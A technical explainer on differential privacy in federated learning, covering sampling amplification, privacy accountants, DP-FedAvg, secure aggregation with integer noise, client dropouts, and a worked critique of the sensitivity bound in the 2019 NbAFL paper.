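Sampling clients reduces their work more than it reduces noise. With n clients in total, a sampled round averages about qn updates, and each coordinate of the average carries noise of zC/(qn). Full participation would need a multiplier of roughly z/q for the same privacy, but it would divide the noise by n, which gives zC/(qn) again. Steinke compares the two for a simple mean and concludes that sampling can at best match the full computation.

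*Differential Privacy in TFF*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, calibrates the noise for a digit classifier trained for 100 rounds on handwriting from 3,383 users, with a target of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Trial runs with about 50 users per round show that the model tolerates z = 0.5, but training diverges at z = 1. The tutorial therefore fixes the ratio of z to users per round at 0.5/50 = 0.01, which keeps the noise on the average constant, and finds that the smallest cohort that meets the target is 120 users, with z = 1.2. The final model reaches 79.6% accuracy, compared with 80.5% without noise.

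If all 3,383 users participated in every round, the same budget would require z = 19.9. The noise on the average would be 0.0059C, less than the 0.01C in the sampled run, but each round would need 28 times as many users.

The tutorial's stated budget covers only the final run. The trial runs used the same people's data, one of them without noise, and their results determined the final run's settings. A complete privacy accounting would include the privacy loss from every run that influences what the server releases.

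### What privacy accountants compute

A privacy accountant is a program that calculates the total (ε, δ) of a training run. Sampling makes this calculation harder because the privacy loss of a sampled round is no longer normally distributed. Measured along the direction of the client's update, in units of the sensitivity, the round's output follows N(0, z²) without the client and the mixture (1 − q)N(0, z²) + qN(1, z²) with the client.

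Before 2016, the best available method reduced each round to one (ε, δ) pair, applied the amplification formula, and combined the pairs using strong composition. Steinke explains that this wastes privacy because it bounds the tail of the privacy loss once for the single round and again for the sum.

Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, replaced it with the moments accountant. For each of a range of values λ, their program computes

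α(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)]

for one sampled round by numerical integration. These quantities add up across rounds, so T identical rounds give Tα(λ). The program bounds the tail once, at the end, by taking the smallest value of e^(Tα(λ) − λε) over all λ as δ. They found λ up to 32 sufficient for their purposes.

For q = 0.01, z = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 rounds, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26, while strong composition gives 9.34. After 40,000 rounds, the values are 2.55 and 24.22. With full participation at z = 4, a single round has ε ≈ 0.93, and 10,000 rounds would have ε above 400. Abadi and colleagues fixed the noise and the number of rounds in advance because adjusting them in response to earlier results requires a more careful analysis.

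Rényi accounting tracks the same moments under a different name. Rényi differential privacy of order α requires E[e^((α−1)L)] ≤ e^((α−1)ε(α)), so λ is α − 1. It adds a sharp formula for sampled Gaussian noise and a better conversion to (ε, δ). zCDP is the special case in which ε(α) is at most ρα at every order, and it works poorly with sampling. Steinke shows that Poisson sampling multiplies ε(α) by roughly q², up to a constant, at low orders but only subtracts about ln(1/q) at high orders. A single ρ would have to cover the high orders too and lose most of the benefit of sampling, so the accountant keeps a separate total for each order.

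The newest accountants use the full probability distribution of the privacy loss instead of its moments. They store one round's distribution on a fine grid and compute the distribution of the sum of T independent losses, usually with a fast Fourier transform. They then compute δ as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)), where L is the total loss over the T rounds. This is exactly the δ that the definition of differential privacy requires. The only error comes from the grid, and the accountant can bound it.

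The choice of accountant changes the reported ε without changing the training. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* calculates ε for an example with z = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 rounds, where each record joins one round on average. Rényi accounting gives an ε of 3.43, and the full privacy loss distribution gives 1.96. Both are valid upper bounds, so an ε from an older paper may overstate the leak if the paper's assumptions about sampling hold.

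### DP-FedAvg

In 2017, McMahan and colleagues combined clipping, Gaussian noise, Poisson sampling and the moments accountant to train a language model of the kind that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. They called the algorithm DP-FedAvg. One round works like this:

1. The server selects each user independently with probability q.
2. Each selected user trains on local data. After every local step, the user's device clips the total change since the start of the round to length C.
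3. The server multiplies each update by the user's weight, adds them up, and divides by qW, where W is the total weight of all users.
4. The server adds Gaussian noise with σ = zC/(qW) to each coordinate of this average and applies the result to the shared model.
5. The moments accountant records the cost of the round.

The denominator qW is the expected weight of the selected users, so the sensitivity of the average is C/(qW). Fixing the denominator also makes the estimate unbiased before clipping. In their tests, training converged about as fast whether the server divided by the expected or the actual weight.

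The simulation used public Reddit posts from 763,430 users, with 1,600 words or other tokens from each. The model was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with 1.35 million parameters and a dictionary of 10,000 words. Local training made one pass over each selected user's text in 20 small batches.

Selecting more users per round reduces the noise needed for a given z, because the sensitivity of the average falls as the number of users grows. With about 100 users per round and C = 20, the sensitivity is 0.2, so z = 1 requires σ = 0.2 on every coordinate. That much noise destroyed the model's accuracy, while σ up to about 0.012 did little harm. With 5,000 users and C = 15, the sensitivity is 0.003, so z = 1 requires only σ = 0.003.

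With these settings, McMahan and colleagues report 17.5% accuracy at predicting the next word after 4,980 rounds, with ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹. A model trained without differential privacy reached the same accuracy in 4,120 rounds of 100 users. The private run therefore processed about 24.9 million user updates, roughly 60 times the 412,000 processed without privacy.

The accuracy and the ε come from two different configurations. Training with 5,000 users per round requires a lot of computation, so the researchers trained with about 100 users at the same σ and used the privacy accountant to calculate ε for 5,000. To check that accuracy would be similar, they compared cohorts of 100 and 1,250 users at σ = 0.012 and found almost identical accuracy curves. The accuracy estimate for 5,000 users is reasonable, since a larger cohort should only make the average steadier, but the model trained with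 about 100 users did not have a useful privacy guarantee.

Their results list σ and C but not z, which follows from z = σ × (users per round)/C:

| Users per round | C | σ on the average | z | q | ε after 5,000 rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.65% | 4.63 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 10 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.22% | 2.31 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 15 | 0.012 | 1.00 | 0.16% | 2.04 | 16.33% |

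The model without clipping or noise scored 17.62% after the same number of rounds. All three private versions have z = 1, so they would have identical privacy if every user took part in every round. The differences in ε come entirely from q. Selecting more users reduces the noise in the averaged update and improves accuracy, but it also includes each user more often, which raises ε.

The loss of 0.13 percentage points in the first row is small compared with the 2.5 points that McMahan and colleagues had seen from training on the wrong kind of text. They found little sign that noise pushed the model towards common words until the noise was strong enough to hurt overall accuracy. They had suspected such a bias because rare words receive fewer real updates.

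Drawing each round's users from a larger population improves privacy without adding noise. If the 5,000 users per round came from 100 million people, ε would fall from 4.63 to 1.15. Another of their calculations uses 1,000 users per round at z = 1 for a million rounds. ε ends at 8.13 with a population of one million and at 0.88 with a billion, even though δ is much smaller for the billion. Selecting 10,000 of the million users per round instead raises ε to 187. Four hospitals cannot benefit from this effect, because leaving some of them out of each round would lose too much data.

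Some of the smaller ε values in these calculations depend more on the accountant than on how much information leaks. For 1,000 users out of a million at z = 3, McMahan and colleagues list ε = 0.47 after a single round. If λ stops at 32, the moments accountant cannot return an ε below ln(1/δ)/32, which is 0.475 for their δ. The simple amplification formula gives about 0.002 for the same round.

### When selection is not independent

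The amplified guarantee holds only if the training code selects participants as the accountant assumes, and often the code doesn't. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which many machine-learning systems handle badly. Abadi and colleagues note that in practice the data is shuffled and cut into equal groups, but they assume independent selection "for ease of analysis". *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes state-of-the-art implementations that still shuffle but report the Poisson guarantee, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that shuffling is still preferred in many large-scale implementations.

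Shuffling the data can give a much larger ε than Poisson sampling. In the example with z = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, Poisson sampling gives ε below 1.96. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* proves that one shuffled pass over the data has ε above 10.99, practically the same as a pass in a fixed order. At z = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

Shuffling fails here because the other records can reveal where the target is. Suppose that every other record contributes −1 and the target contributes +1. Every batch has size b, so the target's batch sums to −b + 2 and all the others sum to −b. With little noise, an attacker can tell which batch has the different sum and therefore which round to examine, despite the random order. Poisson sampling selects the other records independently of the target, so they don't reveal its round.

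Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to several passes over about 46 million advertising records. At ε = 5 and δ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, shuffling needed considerably more noise than Poisson sampling for many batch sizes, even when they reshuffled before every pass and used an optimistic estimate of shuffling's privacy. At equal noise, the two methods produced similarly accurate models. For large ε, Poisson sampling needed more noise than shuffling.

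They also propose a fix for varying batch sizes. The server sets a maximum size, drops any surplus, and pads smaller samples with zero-weight dummy entries. Over T rounds, this increases δ by at most T(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a sample exceeds the maximum. For an expected cohort of 1,000, a maximum of 1,300 and ε = 5, the increase over 5,000 rounds is below 2 × 10⁻¹².

When a server picks exactly m clients at random each round, Steinke's amplification formula still applies, but it needs the replacement rule, because removing one client from a fixed-size sample means adding another. Under that rule, keeping the same z requires twice the noise. He finds that fixed-size and Poisson sampling protect equally well, apart from small constant factors.

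More recent work studies random allocation, which assigns each client to a fixed number of randomly chosen rounds. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for it, and *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) provides a numerical accountant. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) identifies the part of the (ε, δ) curve where such schemes are at least as private as Poisson sampling at the same rate. Its results also cover random check-ins, where each device draws its own round. These schemes have negative dependence, so a client that has already participated is less likely to appear again. With positive dependence and the same participation rate, the Poisson bound fails, by a factor of 3.4 in one small example.

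When phones connect on their own schedules, their participation is likely to be positively dependent. A phone that charges every night is available for many rounds, and one that is rarely plugged in is available for few. The server can select only from phones that are online, so if 2,000 are online and it selects 1,000, each is selected with probability one half, even if the population is a million and the privacy accounting uses q = 0.001. Someone who knows the owner's habits can also rule out the rounds in which the phone was offline. Steinke gives an extreme case in which either everybody takes part, with probability q, or nobody does. Each client still takes part with probability q, but the output may show which happened, so there is no meaningful amplification.

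The DP-FedAvg result depends heavily on this assumption. At q = 0.65%, the average user takes part in about 33 of the 5,000 rounds. Against an attacker who knows which rounds these were, the user has only the protection of 33 full-participation rounds at z = 1, so ε is about 50 instead of 4.6. A server that picks the participants has this information. Some deployed systems avoid the assumption by correlating the noise between rounds, which lets them rely instead on a limit on how often each device takes part.

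## Who adds the noise, and whom does each arrangement protect against?

In DP-FedAvg, the server adds the noise. This arrangement, called central differential privacy, requires the clients to trust the server's operator. The operator receives every clipped update without noise and could store it, lose it in a breach or leave the noise out.

In two other arrangements, the clients add the noise. Under local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update before uploading it. Under distributed differential privacy, each client adds only a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, which contains the full amount of noise.

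| Observer | Central | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every clipped update, without noise | Every update, with full noise | The noisy sum and the list of participants |
| Another client | The noised model after each round | The noised model after each round | The noised model after each round, plus its own noise share |
| Eavesdropper who breaks the connection's encryption | A clipped update, without noise | An update with full noise | A masked update that looks random |
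| User of the final model | The noised model | The noised model | The noised model |

The final model can have the same guarantee in all three cases. A client that adds full local noise keeps its guarantee whatever the server and the other clients do. In the distributed arrangement, the client relies on the cryptography and on the other clients to add their shares of the noise. In hybrids such as Kang Wei and colleagues' 2019 scheme, both the clients and the server add noise. Trusted hardware can also shield the updates from the operator.

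Even with perfect secure aggregation, the privacy guarantee is weaker against the server than against outsiders. The server knows who took part in each round, so random sampling adds no privacy against it. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) therefore applies its sampled ε to analysts who request the model, not to the server.

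The list of participants can be sensitive too, for example if the model concerns a rare disease. *AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, 2023) lets a client prove cryptographically that it is registered without revealing which registered client it is. With 512 clients, a round of training on handwritten digits took a client 3.2 seconds.

### What local noise costs with 10,000 clients

Suppose 10,000 clients take part in a round and each adds independent noise with standard deviation zC. The variances add, so the total noise has standard deviation √10,000 × zC = 100zC. If each client instead adds noise with standard deviation zC/√10,000 = 0.01zC, the total has standard deviation zC, the same as in the central arrangement.

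| Arrangement | σ of each client's noise | σ on the sum | σ on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None (the server adds zC) | zC | 0.0001zC |
| Local, same z and C | zC | 100zC | 0.01zC |
| Local, sensitivity 2C | 2zC | 200zC | 0.02zC |
| Distributed | 0.01zC | zC | 0.0001zC |

With the same noise multiplier z and clipping norm C, local noise makes the average 100 times noisier than central noise does. The factor rises to 200 when the local noise is scaled to the local sensitivity of 2C.

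For one round at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, z is 3.73. In a model with a million parameters, the noise on the average update has a length of about 0.37C in the central arrangement and 75C in the local one, while the average update itself is never longer than C. A round would need 400 million clients to bring the local noise down to the central level.

The same gap appears in simple statistics. The error of a count over n people grows with √n under local noise but stays constant under central noise, according to *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy. The survey cites a Google telemetry system with local noise that missed a signal common to a million users despite collecting billions of reports.

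The distributed arrangement avoids this drawback, but each client's noise gives its own upload almost no protection. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.037C, while two opposite updates of length C are 2C apart, or about 54 standard deviations. Anyone who could remove the cryptographic masks would see each update almost exactly.

### How secure aggregation hides single updates

The best-known protocol, SecAgg, which Google researchers published in 2017, relies on masks that cancel in the sum:

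1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret seed through a key exchange. The server relays the messages but cannot work out the seed.
2. Both clients expand the seed into the same long list of random numbers, one for each parameter. This list is their shared mask.
3. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. With n clients, each upload carries n − 1 masks.
4. The server adds up the uploads. Every mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the sum of the updates remains.

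For example, three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 4, and all arithmetic wraps around at 16, so 16 becomes 0 and 17 becomes 1. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 9, clients 1 and 3 share 14, and clients 2 and 3 share 6. Client 1 uploads 3 + 9 + 14 = 26, which wraps to 10. Client 2 uploads 5 − 9 + 6 = 2, and client 3 uploads 4 − 14 − 6 = −16, which wraps to 0. The uploads 10, 2 and 0 look random, but they sum to 12, the same as 3 + 5 + 4.

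If a client drops out after the others have added their masks, some masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore split their secrets into pieces beforehand and share the pieces with each other. If enough clients remain, the server can use their pieces to reconstruct the missing masks.

Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, found that SecAgg took up 86–91% of the training time in their tests. They made rounds up to 2.4 times faster by splitting the update into chunks and computing on one chunk while sending another.

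### Why the updates must become integers

A mask hides a number perfectly only if every masked value is equally likely. That is possible on a finite set of integers that wraps around at some modulus m, but no uniform distribution covers all real numbers. Floating-point rounding would also stop the masks from cancelling exactly. Model updates consist of real numbers, so each client has to convert them first. In the method of Kairouz and colleagues, the client

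1. clips the update to length C and divides it by a grid size γ;
2. applies a random rotation that all clients share, which spreads the update's length fairly evenly over the coordinates;
3. rounds each coordinate up or down at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise, which is correct on average;
4. adds integer noise and wraps the result around at m.

The server receives the sum, reads it as numbers between −m/2 and m/2, reverses the rotation and multiplies by γ. These steps are post-processing, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

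Rounding can lengthen an update by up to √d grid steps for d parameters, or 1,000 steps for a million parameters. This raises the sensitivity, which requires more noise. To limit the increase, the client repeats the random rounding until the result is short enough, which introduces a small bias.

Wrap-around causes a different error. With 8 bits per coordinate, m is 256, and the server reads a true sum of 130 as −126. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but makes the integers larger and wrap-around more likely. More bits help with both problems but make the upload larger. At 16 bits, an update with a million parameters takes 2 megabytes.

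### Discrete Gaussian and Skellam noise

Clients have to round their values before summing, so the noise they add must consist of integers from the start, and its distribution must remain tractable when thousands of shares are added together. If clients added ordinary Gaussian noise and then rounded, the noise in the sum would no longer be exactly Gaussian. Rounding only the noisy sum would avoid this problem, since it would be harmless post-processing, but the clients' values must already be rounded by then.

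cpSGD, a 2018 system, used binomial noise, which is distributed like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. Binomial noise has a limited range, so some outputs are possible only when a client's data is included. These outputs are rare, but the privacy loss is infinite when one occurs.

Kairouz and colleagues used discrete Gaussian noise, which gives each integer x a probability proportional to e^(−x²/(2σ²)). Adding a single draw gives the same zCDP guarantee as adding continuous Gaussian noise. The sum of two draws is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, but if both have σ² = 3, the logarithm of the ratio between the sum's probabilities and those of a discrete Gaussian never exceeds 10⁻¹². For 10,000 clients who each add noise with σ = 1 to an integer value of sensitivity 1, their bound gives ρ below 0.0002, or an ε of at most about 0.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

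The approximation gets worse when each client's share of the noise is small compared with the grid spacing. At z = 3.73, each of 10,000 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.037C. The grid steps should be no larger than roughly that, and a finer grid takes more bits.

*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) avoids this problem with Skellam noise, the difference between two independent Poisson draws. If n clients each add Skellam noise with variance μ/n, the total noise is exactly Skellam with variance μ. Its privacy loss is slightly larger than that of Gaussian noise, but the difference becomes negligible as μ grows. Standard software already included Poisson samplers, whereas engineers would have had to write their own discrete Gaussian sampler and might have made mistakes.

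In both 2021 papers' experiments, integer noise was almost as accurate as Gaussian noise when the integers had enough bits. In Kairouz and colleagues' tests, integer noise with 16 bits per coordinate nearly matched central Gaussian noise for estimating an average. With 12 bits, their model for predicting tags on Stack Overflow questions converged only at ε = 15. Agarwal and colleagues' integer noise matched Gaussian noise in averaging the vectors of 10,000 clients and in training models on handwriting, Shakespeare and Stack Overflow posts.

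An arrangement that matches the central one also has the same trade-off between accuracy and privacy. In a next-word experiment with 1,000 clients per round, Kairouz and colleagues reached their target accuracy of about 25.2% with a noise multiplier of z ≈ 0.07. With more noise, at z ≈ 0.3, ε was still around 234, so the more accurate model had even less formal protection.

### Dropouts and missing noise

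When a phone drops out of a round because it loses its connection or runs low on battery, its noise is lost along with its update. If 20% of the 10,000 clients drop out, z falls from 3.73 to 3.34 and ε for the round rises from 1 to about 1.13. If half drop out, ε rises to about 1.5.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect over whole training runs. They took the availability patterns of 100 unreliable users from a dataset of 136,000 phones and trained image classifiers with 16 sampled clients per round. The planned ε was 6, but the actual value reached 8.6 after 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 after 300 rounds on CIFAR-100. When training stopped because the privacy budget ran out, accuracy was 19–29% lower than with non-private training.

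The server can add the missing noise. This protects against anyone who sees only the corrected result, but not against the server, which has already seen the sum with too little noise. Clients can also add extra noise in advance, but this requires guessing the dropout rate. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, planning for 50% dropout worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 but noticeably reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100.

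Their solution is for clients to add too much noise and for the server to remove the surplus once it knows who stayed. Suppose four clients take part, the sum needs noise with variance 1, and up to two clients may drop out. Each client adds noise with variance 1/2, built from three independent pieces with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6:

| Clients that drop out | Pieces the server removes from each remaining client | Variance left |
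|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 and 1/6 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| 2 | None | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

A client generates each piece of noise from a short random seed, so it can reveal the seed instead of sending a noise vector as long as the model. The other clients hold backup shares of the seeds in case that client drops out during noise removal.

A dishonest server could understate how many clients dropped out and so remove too much noise. If the system tolerates 60% dropout, this could leave as little as 40% of the intended noise variance. To prevent this, each client signs the round number when it uploads, and the other clients check the signatures before they reveal any seeds.

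A client that stays in the round but leaves out its noise, deliberately or because of a bug, weakens the privacy guarantee for every client. The server can't easily notice, because secure aggregation hides the individual uploads. A client that adds its noise correctly still knows what it added and can subtract it from the result. Capano and colleagues point out that colluding parties can remove all their noise shares this way.

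If k of the n clients might collude or omit their noise, each client should therefore add zC/√(n − k) instead of zC/√n. Allowing for 1% of 10,000 clients raises each share by 0.5%. With four hospitals, allowing for one such hospital raises each share by 15%, and allowing for three requires each hospital to add the full zC.

Kairouz and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal in which all clients generated the same noise from a common seed, because one curious client could then subtract all of it. Several servers can instead generate the noise jointly inside a cryptographic protocol, so that none of them knows its value. This is safer but takes more resources.

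### Noise at every local step

Up to this point, each client has noised one finished update per round, which gives a client-level guarantee however many local steps it took.

Hospitals that want to protect individual patients can instead run differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) locally. At each step, the hospital clips each record's gradient to length at most B, sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and uses the result to update the model. Each step counts as a separate release in the privacy accounting.

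Ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each would need noise of 0.37C on their average update for a client-level ε of 1 in one round. One patient can change the sum of 10,000 clipped gradients by at most B, so for a record-level ε of 1 the average gradient needs noise of only 0.00037B for one step, or 0.0037B for each of 100 steps. This guarantee covers single records but not the hospital as a whole. Clipping every record separately also takes more computation, up to ten times as much in a naive implementation, according to Capano and colleagues.

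If the hospitals use secure aggregation after every step, they can split the noise among themselves as before. Aggregating that often requires a lot of communication, so they would prefer to take many local steps between uploads. But then one record can contribute a gradient of length B at each of S steps, or SB in total, and can also influence the gradients of other records at later steps.

Heikkilä (2024), in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, proposes a way around this by supposing that the N hospitals released their noisy sum after every local step. An accountant could add up the privacy loss of the S releases, each of which contains noise from all N hospitals. The real upload is the total of these hypothetical releases, so by post-processing it should leak no more than they do. Each hospital would then need only 1/√N of the noise it would need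 alone.

In Heikkilä's experiments, making about one pass over the local data between uploads gave higher accuracy than taking a single step at the same privacy budget. The gain was roughly 16 percentage points on clothing images with 10 clients and 20 rounds, and about 4 points each on CIFAR-10 image features and on US income data from 51 clients. Heikkilä simulated a perfectly trustworthy aggregator instead of running a real protocol.

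The proof appears to have a gap. It assumes each step is private for any given starting model, but each hospital continues from its own model, which contains only that hospital's small share of the noise. Suppose one extra patient shifts this model enough to reverse the gradients of the hospital's 999 other patients. The next gradient sum then changes by up to 1,998B from those patients alone, but the privacy accounting allows for a change of only B.

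The hospital's own noise still provides a fallback guarantee. With ten hospitals, a claimed ε of 1 and no sampling of records, that noise alone gives ε ≈ 3.6. With thousands of clients, each client's share of the noise is so small that the fallback is practically worthless.

### Recent designs for groups of institutions

*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) considers institutions that report to regional aggregators, such as banks grouped by country. Each bank clips its own update and adds noise to it, and the regional aggregator forwards only the sum. An observer above the regions sees only the combined update of a large group, but sees the individual noised update of a bank that is alone in its region. If all banks use the same noise multiplier, it has to be high enough to protect the most exposed bank.

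The Fulcrum method lowers the noise in better-covered regions until every region has the same bound on what the observer can learn about a bank's mix of data, such as its share of defaulted loans. For the same worst-case bound, accuracy at ε = 0.99 improved by up to 14.84 percentage points on images and 12.16 on text, but there was no gain when all regions were equally exposed. The regional aggregator still sees each bank's upload, however, and the method reduces the noise on the uploads that have the most neighbours. Secure aggregation within each region would prevent the aggregator from seeing individual uploads.

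*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) calls a design with local noise "distributed". Each client adds its full amount of Laplace noise, then splits the noisy update into random pieces for several servers. No single server can learn anything about the update from its piece, but the sum carries the full noise of every client. Wei and colleagues report much better accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting doesn't change the sum, so it can't explain the improvement if the noise is the same.

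Institutions can also outsource the training. They encrypt their data and send it to several servers, which train the model without decrypting the data and add noise before revealing the model. Neither the institutions nor the servers see the intermediate models, so they can't apply gradient inversion to them. Capano and colleagues found this up to 30 times slower than federated learning, even without differential privacy. One system they describe cut the time by a factor of 100 by having clients first extract useful features from their images, so the servers only had to train a simple model.

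## How sound is the 2019 analysis of noising models before upload?

*Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes noising before model aggregation (NbAFL), a hybrid method in which both the clients and the server add noise. The paper's claim that little noise is needed to protect single records depends on a sensitivity bound that is wrong, in the worst case by a factor equal to the number of records a client holds. Later papers have reused the paper's formulas.

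### How the scheme works

Each round of NbAFL has four steps:

1. Every client finds the model w that minimises Fᵢ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w′‖², where Fᵢ is the average loss on its own records and w′ is the current shared model. The second part, called a proximal term, penalises moving far from the shared model.
2. The client clips the whole model to length C, whereas DP-FedAvg clips only the update.
3. The client adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate and uploads the result.
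4. The server averages the uploads, adds more noise if the formula below requires it, and broadcasts the new shared model.

Wei and colleagues assume an honest server and worry about outsiders. An outsider may intercept up to L of a client's uploads and sees all T broadcasts. Each client therefore adds noise with

σ = cLΔ/ε,  where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) and Δ = 2C/m.

Here m is the number of records held by the smallest client, and Δ is the claimed sensitivity of one client's model to the replacement of one record. The factor L comes from dividing ε equally among the L uploads, which adds more noise than Gaussian composition requires.

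The broadcasts need separate treatment. If N clients have equal weight, replacing one record moves the average by at most Δ/N, so T broadcasts need noise of cTΔ/(Nε) on the average. The clients' own noise already contributes cLΔ/(√N ε). The server only has to make up the difference in variance, which gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

σ_server = 2cC √(T² − L²N) / (mNε)  if T > L√N, and 0 otherwise.

T is the planned length of the run, so this rule fixes the server's noise for every round in advance. With 50 clients and L = 1, the threshold is √50 ≈ 7.1, so the server adds noise in any run planned for eight or more rounds. In a run of 25 rounds, the server supplies 92% of the noise variance. If outsiders can intercept every upload, L equals T and the server adds no noise.

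### What the experiments tested

Wei and colleagues trained a small network with 256 hidden units on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. In the main tests, 50 clients trained for 25 rounds with δ = 0.01 and ε of 50, 60 or 100. Loss fell and accuracy rose as ε grew. At ε = 60, going from 50 to 100 clients also helped. All the experiments measured how well the model learned, and the researchers did not attack the model or check how much one record could change it.

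Such budgets guarantee almost no privacy. An ε of 50 sets no practical limit on what an attacker can learn, and a δ of 0.01 would by itself allow a procedure that publishes each training image with probability 1%, or about 600 of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

If we accept the claimed sensitivity, the wasteful composition makes the real guarantee stronger than the stated one. At a nominal ε of 50, each broadcast has a noise multiplier of at least 25c/50 ≈ 1.55. Twenty-five broadcasts leak as much as one release with a noise multiplier of 0.31, which satisfies ε ≈ 12 at δ = 0.01. An attacker trying to tell which of two versions of a record a client held could still succeed 81% of the time with 1% false alarms. At a nominal ε of 100, the true ε is about 35 and the attacker almost always succeeds.

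The derivation for a variant that picks K of the N clients at random each round is also flawed, because it bounds the privacy loss in only one direction. When 20 of 50 clients are picked, each client sits out with probability 0.6, so changing a client's record cannot reduce any outcome's probability below 0.6 times its original value. The formula treats this floor as sufficient protection, but the change can still make an outcome enormously more likely. At ε = 50, the formula therefore gives zero server noise for any run of up to 97 rounds, whatever L is.

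If L = 1 and a client participates in 10 of 25 rounds, the clients' noise gives ε ≈ 90 instead of 50 against someone who knows which rounds these were, even with the claimed sensitivity. Wei and colleagues found that random selection gave a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy than using every client, but some of that advantage may come from the missing noise.

### The sensitivity claim

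Clipping alone guarantees that two possible models from one client are at most 2C apart. The claimed bound of 2C/m is far smaller, and the division by m comes from one step in the derivation. Wei and colleagues define the trained model as the minimiser of the average loss over the client's m records. They then set it equal to the average of the minimisers found for each record separately. If that were right, replacing one record would change one of the m terms by at most 2C, so the average would move by at most 2C/m.

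The step works in special cases. If every record's loss is a quadratic with the same curvature, as in estimating a mean, the best model for all the records is the average of the best models for each record. In general, though, a record with a more sharply curved loss has more influence on the best overall model.

Suppose a client has 100 records and a model with one parameter, w. Every record has the loss ½w², which has curvature 1 and its minimum at 0, so the trained model is w = 0. Now replace one record with another whose loss is (99/2)(w − C)², with curvature 99 and its minimum at C. The new model is where the slopes cancel:

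99w + 99(w − C) = 0,  so  w = C/2.

One record out of 100 has moved the model by C/2, which is 25 times the claimed maximum of 2C/100 = 0.02C. Clipping doesn't change either model, because both already have length at most C.

The error leaves uploads much less private than intended. For one upload at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, NbAFL's formula gives σ ≈ 0.097C, which puts the two models in the example more than five standard deviations apart. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an attacker could tell them apart 99.8% of the time. The true ε is about 35 rather than 1.

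The example and the derivation it tests both omit the proximal term. Adding one with μ = 1 and a shared model at 0 reduces the movement to 0.33C, which is still about 17 times the claimed limit.

No bound much below 2C can hold for every loss. If all 100 losses are instead centred at −C, replacing one with a loss of curvature 9,801 centred at C moves the model from −C to 0.98C, a distance of 1.98C.

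Replacing 2C/m with 2C multiplies all the noise in NbAFL by m. The threshold T > L√N stays the same, since both sides of the comparison grow by the same factor. If the 50 clients share MNIST's training images equally, m is 1,200. The network has about 203,500 parameters, so at ε = 50, with 25 rounds and L = 1, the noise on the average model has total length 0.023C under the published formula. With sensitivity 2C, the noise would have length 28C, and training would be hopeless because the average model itself is never longer than C.

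A typical handwritten digit probably moves the network by much less than 2C, and the published noise may well stop some attacks. But differential privacy has to protect every possible record, and NbAFL has no proof that its noise does.

### Ways to earn the division by m

Dividing by the number of records is valid if something limits each record's influence. The simplest way is to clip every record's gradient. In *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, each client clips these gradients, averages them, takes one step with learning rate η and then adds noise to the model. Replacing one of m records moves that model by at most 2ηC/m, where C now limits the norm of each record's gradient. The follow-up also replaces the linear composition with the moments accountant.

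*DP-FedSOFIM* (Nair, Sen and colleagues, 2026) also clips each record's gradient and uploads a noisy average, and its uploads have sensitivity 2C/m for the same reason. The experiments used 20 clients and privacy budgets from ε = 0.5 to 10. But each client adds only 1/√20 of the noise needed for the sum, so the full guarantee applies to the aggregate and not to the individual uploads, which the server can see.

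NbAFL's training step also provides a way to bound how far replacing one record can move the model, although the paper doesn't use it. If each loss Fᵢ is convex, the proximal term gives the local objective a curvature of at least μ. If every record's gradient also has length at most β, replacing one record changes the slope at the old minimum by at most 2β/m, so the new minimum is at most 2β/(mμ) away. Clipping the model afterwards cannot increase this distance. The bound requires exact minimisation and a known β, neither of which is realistic for a neural network.

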